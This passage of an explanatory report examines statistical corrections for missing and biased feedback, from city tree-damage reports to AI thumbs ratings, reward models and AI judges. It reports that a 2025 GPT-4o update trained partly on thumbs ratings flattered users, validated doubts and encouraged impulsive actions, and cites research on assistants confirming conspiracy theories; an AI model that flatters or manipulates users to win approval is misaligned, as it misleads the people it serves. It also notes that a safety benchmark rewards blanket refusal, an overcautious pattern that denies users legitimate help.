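4. Add up the further reports across all incidents of one type, and divide by the total time on their clocks. This gives the reporting rate λ.
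5. Calculate 1/λ, the average time between the start of a problem and its first report.

The first report doesn't count towards the rate, because every incident in the data has one. The observation period can't end just before the second report, or the count of later reports would always be zero. It can end sooner for incidents with many reports, as happens when the city gives them priority. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate remains valid as long as when the period ends depends on the reporting rate only through the reports received so far.

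Suppose neighbourhoods A and B each have 100 reported fallen branches, and the city removes each branch ten days after its first report. A's branches receive 200 further reports in 1,000 branch-days, a rate of 0.2 a day, so the average wait for a first report is 5 days. B's receive 50, a rate of 0.05 a day and an average wait of 20 days. If residents clear away any branch that nobody has reported within 20 days, the chance that a branch is reported is 1 − exp(−20λ), where λ is the daily reporting rate. This gives 98% in A and 63% in B, so A had about 102 fallen branches and B about 158. Estimating these totals, unlike estimating the reporting rates, requires knowing how long unreported branches stay in place.

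### Who waits longest

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between 2017 and 2020. They used a regression to compare boroughs while holding the type of problem, the tree's condition and an inspector's risk score constant. The table shows the estimated average wait for a first report about a tree of average size:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
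|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The wait in Queens is about twice as long in every row because the regression applies one factor to all of a borough's reporting rates. Smaller areas differed more, with some parts of downtown Manhattan reporting at three times the rate of parts of Queens.

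In New York, reporting rates were higher in areas with greater population density, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger White share of the population, and lower in areas with a larger Black share. A one-standard-deviation increase in the White share was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. Areas with a larger Hispanic share also had slightly higher rates, and poverty had no clear association, so reporting rates did not consistently fall with disadvantage. In Chicago, where the researchers studied more than 900,000 reports, population density and the Black share had the same associations as in New York, but some other characteristics did not.

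Areas with higher estimated reporting rates had slightly fewer reported incidents per tree, so a city that treated few reports as a sign of reluctance to report would have chosen the wrong areas to help.

Unequal reporting also adds to unequal service. The most dangerous tree problems typically took about two days from start to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. Reporting explains only part of the difference between boroughs, since Bronx residents reported such problems quickly but the city was slow to deal with them. The parks department is considering inspections in areas with low reporting rates.

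Storms show roughly when trees fell, so Liu and colleagues checked their estimated delays against storm data and report that the data support them. They also found that areas with higher reporting rates had higher voter turnout. This makes the results more plausible but does not test whether an estimated delay of four days is accurate.

The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate, and that the city records duplicates. It suits a pothole that many strangers pass, but not bedbugs in a flat, where the only witnesses know each other. Incidents of the same recorded type can also differ in how many people see them. Tree branches on busy corners are more likely to get a first report, so they are overrepresented in the data, and the estimated rate can be too high for branches on quiet streets. The researchers partly account for this by allowing for the possibility that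 some incidents attract no further reports.

### AI failures that many people see

Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could work for software bugs, which many users can report separately. Some AI failures are similar:

| Failure | Do many people encounter it? | Could duplicates reveal the reporting rate? |
|---|---|---|
| The service goes down | Yes | Yes, if people report it independently |
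| The assistant gives many users the same wrong election date | Yes | Yes, if the company groups reports that describe it in different words |
| An update breaks a common coding task | Yes, mostly programmers | Yes, for programmers |
| The assistant misreads one patient's test results | No | No |
| The assistant encourages one person's delusion | No | No |

An AI company also has information about shared failures that a city lacks, because once it knows about a wrong answer, it can search its logs for everyone who received that answer. If 2,000 people saw the wrong election date and ten reported it, the reporting rate is 0.5%. The company can compare this rate across groups of users without relying on duplicate reports.

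Neither approach helps much with private failures. Two people who receive bad medical advice on different days experience separate events, even if the cause is the same. A patient who believes the advice has no reason to complain, so the company may be wrong to assume that these people are as likely to complain as someone who sees a wrong date. Complaints also aren't always independent, because one that spreads on social media may prompt thousands of others. An analyst who counted those as independent duplicates would overestimate how readily people report.

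### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal. The update shows how voluntary feedback can affect an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

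According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory from earlier conversations and fresher data. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A calculation shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but three points higher on predicted thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal 0.8, the flattering answer loses by 0.2 points. At weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

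OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model because users seemed to like it. As with Meta's hearts, any bias in the ratings used for training could also affect the test.

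OpenAI's account does not show that the people who rated answers were an unrepresentative minority. The company does not report how many users gave ratings, who they were or how they differed from everyone else. Its explanation is an early assessment that does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Flattery may please most people at first, in which case immediate ratings from a random sample would have favoured it too. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, supports this reading by attributing the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

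Research on another assistant also suggests that timing matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing every message in a romantic dispute. In Claude's feedback data, users gave such conversations a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. In a separate sample, some users who had sent messages written by the AI later returned to say they regretted it, which a rating given straight after the answer can't record.

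These ratings also come from volunteers, so the study does not rule out selection. Potentially distorting conversations became more common in the feedback data during 2025, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues note that a change in who gives feedback could be one reason. To tell whether timing or selection is the problem, a company could ask a random sample of users about an answer immediately and again a few weeks later. Timing is the problem if the sample likes the flattery at first and regrets it later, while selection is the problem if only the volunteers like it.

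### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the model returned only for paying subscribers.

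OpenAI (2026) later said that some Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could choose between models at the time. If 5% of users paid and the 0.1% refers to everyone, 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. Free users who missed it would not appear in the figure, because they had lost access in August. A daily figure also misses most people who used the model once a week.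 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so even 0.1% could represent several hundred thousand people a day.

A usage share also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune shortly before the retirement, described a revolt by users who found the newer model cold. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned trust in OpenAI and its response, another 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

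The posts are good evidence that some people felt strongly, but weak evidence of how many did. One person can post many times, and people who join a campaign encourage each other to write. The protest may therefore overstate how many people needed GPT-4o, while the model's share of usage may understate the need. A random survey of users, including those on the free plan, could have measured both how many wanted GPT-4o and how much they would lose without it. Strong attachment could also differ from a considered preference, since OpenAI had already had to correct this model for flattery.

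### Corrections written in conversation

A user who writes "that command would delete every account" identifies the fault, unlike one who only clicks thumbs-down. Researchers disagree about how useful such messages are for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as a way to understand users but a noisy learning signal. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the noise comes largely from how researchers judge the results.

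They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model introduce four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential condition. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with simulated user feedback and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 comments from real conversations:

| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
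|---|---|---|
| Larger model, introduced errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, introduced errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real comments | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real comments | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge often missed the improvement. In the real conversations where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who relied on the judge might conclude that the users' comments were useless.

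The evidence from introduced errors is stronger because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For real comments, they counted a problem as fixed if a model judged that the new answer addressed the comment, which favours answers written with the comment in view. Agreement beyond chance between that model and a human checker was high for introduced errors (0.81 out of 1) but low for real comments (0.24).

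Many corrections also concern only one person. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan is expressing a personal preference, and the original recipe was not wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model separate such cases from corrections that would help anyone who asked the same question, and it classified 47.9% as helpful to anyone. Training on all the corrections would risk teaching the assistant the tastes of the people who write them.

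The result also bears on using an AI judge to predict what silent users would have said. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested one model at both judging answers and improving them. It recognised the correct answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, but only 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. An AI judge may therefore be least reliable on the problems that only a user would have noticed.

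### People who have to answer

Paying people to rate every answer removes the choice to stay silent, but some will then rate answers they have no opinion about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant saw the same greeting and reply three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

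When the same person rated two similar prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given the same exchange clearly different scores. They attributed 25 of these to the participant having no real preference, usually because the exchange was too trivial to have an opinion about.

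Volunteers can skip responses they have no opinion about, such as a greeting, so their ratings are more likely than a paid panel's to reflect an actual opinion. A paid panel, however, can include people whose opinions would otherwise be missing. A panel that allowed "no preference" as an answer would keep some of both advantages.

Inconsistent ratings do not simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

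The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to vary, so part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from the scale. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore remove lenient ones, including people with a considered view that fewer prompts are harmful. The researchers found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company could not avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people. It is still an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

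## Controlled tests of statistical corrections for AI feedback

A feedback log contains no record of what silent users thought, so it cannot show whether a statistical correction has recovered their views. Researchers get round this by starting with data in which every case already has a label:

1. Treat the existing labels as the truth.
2. Choose a rule for which labels to hide, for example one that keeps more complaints than praise.
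3. Give the method only the remaining labels.
4. Compare its estimates with the labels that were hidden.

Chang and Wiens tested their correction for missing sepsis tests in this way. The design measures error exactly, but only for the chosen rule. A researcher can easily pick a rule that suits the method, so success under one rule is weak evidence of success under another. A method that fails even under a favourable rule is unlikely to do better with real users.

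### Sorting copied answers into four groups

Wang and colleagues used this design to test ImplicitRM, a way of training a reward model on acts such as copying an answer. It builds on their four combinations of liking an answer or not and acting on a preference or not. Let ŷ be the estimated chance that the user liked an answer, and t̂ the estimated chance that the user acts. Two small neural networks produce these estimates from a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Training repeats four steps:

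1. Calculate ŷ and t̂ for a batch of answers.
2. Put each copied answer in the "liked and acts" group. Divide each uncopied answer among the other three groups, in these shares:
   - liked, does not act: ŷ(1 − t̂) / (1 − ŷt̂)
   - disliked, acts: (1 − ŷ)t̂ / (1 − ŷt̂)
   - disliked, does not act: (1 − ŷ)(1 − t̂) / (1 − ŷt̂)
3. Add the two "liked" shares to get a provisional label for preference, and the two "acts" shares to get one for action.
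4. Hold these labels fixed and adjust each network towards its own.

With ŷ = 0.6 and t̂ = 0.1, an uncopied answer gets a preference label of 0.54 / 0.94, or 57%. A method that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would label it zero.

The researchers simulated copying in three datasets. HelpSteer has ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback has overall quality scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of how harmful an answer is. They split each scale at its median into good and bad answers, hid some of the good labels from the training data, and tested the models on complete labels. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that gives every answer the average score:

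| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (uncopied means disliked) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and doubly robust estimation did worse on two of the three datasets. Wang and colleagues explain that these methods are designed for explicit ratings. To apply them to copying, the researchers had to count every uncopied answer as disliked, and reweighting does not remove those false negatives.

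ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but SelectMix had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A model can rank answers perfectly and still have a poor R² if its scores are all too low. This would happen if users copied 30% of the answers they like, whatever the topic, because a model that predicted copying perfectly would give every answer 30% of its correct score. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from restoring the scale of the scores.

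### What the unbiasedness theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues' proof of unbiasedness assumes that the group probabilities are correct. These probabilities come from the two networks being trained, so they are correct only if training has already found the right answer.

The example of users who copy 6% of answers shows why this matters. Suppose the networks currently estimate that 60% of answers are liked and 10% of users act. The next step counts the copied 6% as fully liked and the other 94% as 57% liked. The average is 60%, so the estimate doesn't change. If the networks instead estimate that 10% of answers are liked and 60% of users act, uncopied answers count as only 4% liked. The average is then 10%, so this estimate doesn't change either, and the procedure keeps whichever explanation it started with.

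The simulation also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. It first had users always act on a good answer and act on a bad one half the time. This conflicts with the proof, which assumes that acting does not depend on preference once the prompt and answer are known, but the data are unaffected because nobody copies a bad answer in either case. The researchers then hid copies at random until only a chosen share of the good answers had one, so every good answer in a dataset had the same chance of having a visible copy. The simulation therefore left out the method's main motivation, which was that people copy factual answers far more often than casual conversation.

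In one test, freezing the network that estimates action lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646. The researchers take this as evidence that readiness to act varies between answers. But freezing the network also stops it from learning the overall rate of action, which could lower R² even if the rate were the same for every answer.

The underlying language model was already a reward model, so its representations probably contained information about human preferences. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ImplicitRM also improved on the uncorrected method when built on ordinary language models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, R² rose from 0.479 to 0.755.

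ImplicitRM helped most when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over no correction was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers were copied, and 0.10 when 90% were. Real feedback can be much scarcer. If half of Meta AI's replies deserved a heart, the 0.1% that receive one would be 0.2% of the deserving replies.

### Training an assistant on the corrected rewards

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better assistant. Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two small language models, then tested the results on harmful requests. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, marked each response safe or unsafe:

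| Language model and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no correction | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SelectMix | 90.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, no correction | 90.8% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, SelectMix | 95.8% | 95.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% |

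The ranking is the same in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that the correction affected behaviour. However, the judge's instructions count any refusal as safe, so an assistant that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100%. The comparison has no measure of helpfulness to rule this out. The comparison also concerns harmfulness, which people seldom signal by copying, so it does not show that real copying data would make an assistant safer.

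### Correcting thumbs ratings by topic

Morandi and Viswanathan estimate the share of satisfactory answers across a whole system from thumbs ratings. They group conversations by topic. Within each topic, a Bayesian model estimates the share of satisfactory answers, the chance that a satisfied user responds, and how many times more likely a dissatisfied user is to respond. They then average the topics' satisfaction estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. Since thumbs counts alone cannot determine three unknowns, the model needs prior assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more likely dissatisfied users are to do so.

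The test used 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback. An answer counted as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% did. The test then simulated ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

Only 26.2% of the simulated ratings were positive. Standard weighting raised the estimate to 37.9%, and the informed model to 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. A version that let response rates vary by topic but had only vague priors gave 30.0%. Another version used the same pair of response rates for every topic and overshot to 84.7%, with an interval only three points wide.

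Most of the informed model's improvement comes from its assumption about who responds. Its central assumption is that dissatisfied users respond at 2.5 times the rate of satisfied users. Entering that ratio into the simple formula for thumbs counts raises the estimate from 26.2% to 47%, without any topics or Bayesian computation.

The model's assumptions happen to be very close to the rule that generated the data:

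| | Simulator | Informed model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a satisfied user responds | 2% to 12%, average 7% | Centred on 7% |
| Spread of that chance (standard deviation of its logarithm) | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | 1 to 10, median 3.2 | Centred on 2.5 |
| Spread of that ratio (same measure) | 0.66 | 0.6 |

Morandi and Viswanathan present the assumptions as general knowledge any operator would have, but they also say they calibrated the 7% on the simulator. The test therefore shows how well the model works when its assumptions are nearly right. They repeated it 50 times with new response rates, and the interval contained the true value every time. But they drew those rates from the same distribution as before, so the repetitions do not test what happens when an operator's assumptions are wrong.

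Another set of tests comes closer to doing so by changing the highest ratio the simulator could draw. The table shows the error in percentage points:

| Dissatisfied users respond | Raw average | Standard weighting | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as satisfied users | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times as often | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times as often | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times as often | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

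When both groups responded equally often, the informed model was five times as far from the truth as the raw average, because it corrected for a distortion that was not there. Its interval still contained the true value, but an operator who reported only the central estimate would have been better off without the correction. If dissatisfied users are much more likely to respond, as Morandi and Viswanathan expect, the model is far better than the alternatives. The choice therefore depends on how much more often dissatisfied users respond, which an operator cannot learn from the ratings.

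The informed model predicted held-out feedback only about as well as the simpler model that was wrong by 26 points, so we can't choose between them by predictive fit either.

### Prompts that fit no topic

The software that groups prompts by topic discarded 9,768 of the 20,000 cases, or 49%, because too few other prompts resembled theirs. Morandi and Viswanathan defend this by arguing that the estimate for a tiny group would mostly reflect the prior. Their estimate of 54.8% therefore covers only the 51% of cases with common prompts. Without any assumption about the rest, overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 28% to 77%, before allowing for error in the estimate.

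Discarding prompts that resemble few others would also leave some people out of the quality estimate, even if they rated every answer. Someone with a rare illness, an unusual job or a question about a small country's tax rules is more likely to write such a prompt. An operator could at least have people judge a random sample of the discarded conversations.

Setting the assumptions from a dashboard's thumbs counts can also go badly wrong for a good system. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this shortcut would tolerate any true satisfaction rate from 30% to 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. But their introduction describes a production system with an estimated true quality of 83%, which is outside that range.

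Suppose 90% of answers are satisfactory, 7% of satisfied users respond, and dissatisfied users respond three times as often. Then 6.3% of answers would get a thumbs-up and 2.1% a thumbs-down. The shortcut would imply that dissatisfied users respond only a third as often as satisfied ones. The original default of 2.5 would give a much better estimate, 88% satisfactory.

### Choosing whose labels to buy

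ImplicitRM and the thumbs model work with whatever feedback arrives. A developer who can pay to ask people directly has to decide whom to ask, and about what. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition for this decision in *Who Should We Listen to More?*. An AI model first uses a profile of each person to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The developer then buys true labels for a limited number of comparisons and keeps the AI's predictions for the rest.

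Each person i gets a score for how accurately the resulting data represent them:

Uᵢ = 1 − average squared error of the labels for person i.

A bought label has an error of zero. The method combines these scores into a measure of welfare:

J = Σ wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ.

The weight wᵢ is higher for people whom the developer has chosen to prioritise, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.5 in the main tests. The number ρ controls how much priority goes to people whom the data represent badly. At ρ = 1, only the weighted average matters. As ρ becomes more negative, the worst-represented people count for more, until their accuracy decides everything, much as distributionally robust optimisation protects the worst-served users. (At ρ = 0, the formula uses a logarithm instead.)

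The developer cannot know how wrong an AI prediction is before buying the label. The method estimates this from three other AI models. If p is the original prediction that the person prefers answer A, and μ is the average prediction of the other three, the expected squared error is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

Buying that label then raises welfare by roughly

(s / M) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1),

where M is the number of comparisons per person. The method buys the label with the largest estimated gain, updates that person's score, and repeats until the budget runs out.

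Suppose two people have the same weight, but one has a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7. At ρ = −5, the setting in the main tests, an equally uncertain label is worth about 2.5 times as much for the second person, or (1.4 / 1.2)⁶. People's scores were much closer together in the synthetic data. The worst-represented tenth in the African collection averaged 0.77, compared with 0.82 overall, so a label for them was worth only about 25% more than a label for someone with the overall average score.

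Ding and colleagues prove that buying one label at a time in this way gives the highest possible estimated welfare for the budget. Each label improves only one person's score, and each further label for that person adds no more than the last, so taking the largest available gain at every step never spends money that would raise estimated welfare more if spent on other labels.

The guarantee covers estimated welfare, which can be wrong if the AI models share a mistake. Suppose the original model gives 90% to answer A while the others average 30%. The estimated error is 0.57, so this label is a priority. If all the models give 90%, the estimated error is 0.09, even if the person prefers B and the true error is 0.81. The method would then tend not to buy that label. Shared mistakes seem most likely for people about whom all the models had little training data.

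### How much the bought labels helped

The main tests used four collections of synthetic people, described as living in Africa, Asia, North America and Europe. A language model also generated their "true" preferences, which stood in for human labels. With labels for 20% of comparisons, the method raised average accuracy in the African collection from 81.9% to 90.2%. Choosing which comparisons to label at random gave 85.5%, and choosing them with access to all the true labels gave 96.7%.

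Ding and colleagues then trained models on the mixed labels. The method recovered 75–86% of the improvement in predicting preferences that a full set of true labels would have brought over AI predictions alone. The best competing method recovered 50–59%. The two methods differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which implies that models trained on AI labels and models trained on true labels differed by only about one to two points.

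The choice of whom to prioritise had little effect on the trained models. Before training, switching from equal weights to the setting that favoured a chosen tenth of people raised the accuracy of that group's labels by about four points. But in two collections where the researchers trained models under four settings, no measure of accuracy for people in the pool varied by more than 0.13 points. Buying more informative labels clearly helped the trained model, but there is much weaker evidence that a developer can use the welfare formula to help a particular group.

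The welfare formula counts only people in the pool, so the method never spends money to represent anyone else. People outside the pool can still benefit if they resemble people in it. The trained models also became better at predicting the preferences of synthetic people who were left out of the purchase and training. But those people came from the same collections, so the result does not show that someone with very different needs would benefit.

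Thirteen human raters also ranked answers from four of the trained models, in 96 cases the researchers chose. The method's answers ranked 2.30 on average, close to the 2.31 of a model trained on all the true labels and better than the 2.75 for random buying. The raters judged whether an answer suited a written profile, so the test did not measure whether a person with that profile would like it.

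Ding and colleagues also gave the buying rule a harder test, on real survey answers from OpinionQA, but did not train a model on the results. The dataset contains 3,130 Americans' answers to 30 multiple-choice questions each. The AI's predictions scored 42–44% on the same measure of accuracy, while giving every option equal probability would have scored 60–67%, depending on the number of options. With a fifth of the true answers bought, the data still scored only 58–60%, about 3.5 points better than the best alternative. For these people, the data would have been more accurate if the developer had replaced the remaining AI predictions with equal probabilities.

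The labeling budgets were also large. In the African collection, 20% of comparisons means 9,424 labels from 77 people, or about 122 each. The simulation assumes that everyone the method chooses will answer, but the people whose answers AI models predict least accurately may be hard to recruit or may quit early.

### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

Developers often use an AI judge to label far more answers than people could. A small set of human labels can then measure the judge's average error, a technique called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version:

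corrected estimate = AI average − average of (AI label − human label) in the checked sample.

Suppose an AI judge approves 70% of 10,000 answers. People check another 400 chosen at random and approve 60% of them, while the judge approves 72%. The judge's approval rate is 12 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 58%. This correction works whatever the judge's mistakes depend on, including the quality of the answer, because a random sample will include those mistakes in proportion. If people choose which answers to check, that proportion is no longer guaranteed.

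The gain in precision depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If it wrongly approves 16% of answers and wrongly rejects 4%, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. With the 400 human labels alone, the margin would be 4.8 points, so the 10,000 AI labels add little. If those error rates were 4% and 1%, the margin would fall to about 2.4 points.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. Their main method changes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, in direct preference optimisation:

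corrected loss = average loss on AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with trusted label) on trusted pairs.

The trusted pairs of answers may come from a different source than the AI-labelled pairs. The weight w allows for this by being higher for trusted pairs that the source of the AI-labelled pairs would have been more likely to produce.

The researchers gave an AI judge a different bias in each of three tasks. In film reviews it favoured whichever answer came first, in summaries it favoured length, and in dialogue it favoured answers that the judge model itself would have been likely to write. The biased judge agreed with the trusted labels 63–67% of the time. By default, trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat a comparison text:

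| Task | Trusted and AI labels simply mixed | Corrected | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about half the gap in film reviews and around a third in the other two tasks. It also reduced the number of trusted labels needed. For summaries, the corrected method with 10% trusted labels won 73.4% of comparisons, about as many as simple mixing with 30% (72.5%).

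AI models, not people, supplied the trusted labels in these experiments. A model that scores sentiment labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogues. The same two models also scored the results in the table, so the test shows that a method can recover one AI model's preferences from the biased labels of another. When a GPT model that had no part in the training compared the outputs, the advantage over simple mixing shrank from 2.8 to 2.2 points for summaries and from 2.6 to 1.6 points for dialogue. The margin of error for the dialogue results is about 1.9 points, so the 1.6-point advantage could be due to chance.

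More trusted labels did not always help. Xia and colleagues tested a second method, which generates new answers during training. Its success rate on summaries, as judged by the GPT model, fell from 68.2% with 5% trusted labels to 63.5% with 30%.

The theory also assumes that the trusted and AI-labelled pairs have the same mix of prompts. A correction learned only from active users' prompts would miss the judge's errors on the tasks that other people would bring.

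### Live users

These tests draw each simulated rating independently, one for each answer, whereas real ratings are clustered because a few people supply many of them. If the 1,700 or so ratings in Morandi and Viswanathan's main test had come from 170 people who each gave ten nearly identical ratings, they would contain little more information than 170 independent ratings. An interval that treated all 1,700 as independent would then be about three times too narrow.

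Users' readiness to respond can also change over time, whereas a simulator's rule stays fixed. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that an operator can keep the same assumptions across new versions of a model as long as the feedback buttons don't change. The protests over GPT-4o are a reason to doubt this. People who feel a company has taken something from them may start using the thumbs-down button to protest, and others may stop rating because they think nobody is listening.

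Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the model's estimate against the average in a set of real conversations that people have judged directly, though they have not yet done so for a live system. In research on search rankings, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested its correction of an AI judge on a public benchmark and in a production A/B test, in which a live service gives different versions to different users.

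Even a live test covers only people who use the service. Hiding labels imitates a person who asks a question and then gives no feedback, but it cannot supply the questions of people who never opened the assistant. Researchers could remove a whole group's prompts and labels, then test the finished model on that group. This would imitate missing users better, but the group would still consist of people whom someone had been able to recruit.

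## Collection designs: reaching people the data leave out

Every correction of a feedback log relies on an assumption about the people who left no feedback. Survey researchers have faced this problem for decades, and their main remedy is to pick some of the people who didn't respond at random and make a serious effort to get answers from them. An AI company can do the same with its own users, but people who have never used its service aren't on its lists, so it has to recruit them elsewhere.

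### Random invitations

A feedback button leaves users to decide when they have something to report. The operator can instead select conversations at random and invite the user to give feedback on each one. It then knows every conversation's chance of being selected, which it doesn't know when users volunteer feedback. Invitations reach people who would not have noticed the button or thought of using it, but anyone can still ignore the request.

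Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks users in some sessions how Claude is doing. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, customers can set the probability that the question appears. The prompt records only a rating or a dismissal from the session. Recording dismissals lets an analyst distinguish people who declined to answer from people who never saw the question. The responses could serve as a check on models trained with other feedback, because Anthropic does not train its models on them.

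Turning off telemetry (automatic usage reports) also turns off the survey, so some of the most privacy-conscious users can never be selected. Sampling sessions instead of people also favours heavy users. If the question appears in 2% of sessions, someone with 50 sessions a week has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once that week, while someone with one session has a 2% chance. A company that wants each person to count equally can sample people first and then one session from each.

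### Following up people who did not answer

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed drawing a second random sample from the people who had not answered a survey. If n₁ of the n people in the original sample answered and n₀ did not, the estimate is

(n₁ × m₁ + n₀ × m₀) / n,

where m₁ is the average among the first respondents and m₀ is the average in the follow-up sample. The follow-up sample represents all n₀ non-respondents. Because a lottery chose its members, the estimate is unbiased even when silence depends on the answer itself, which defeats ordinary weighting. But everyone in the follow-up sample has to answer, or nearly everyone.

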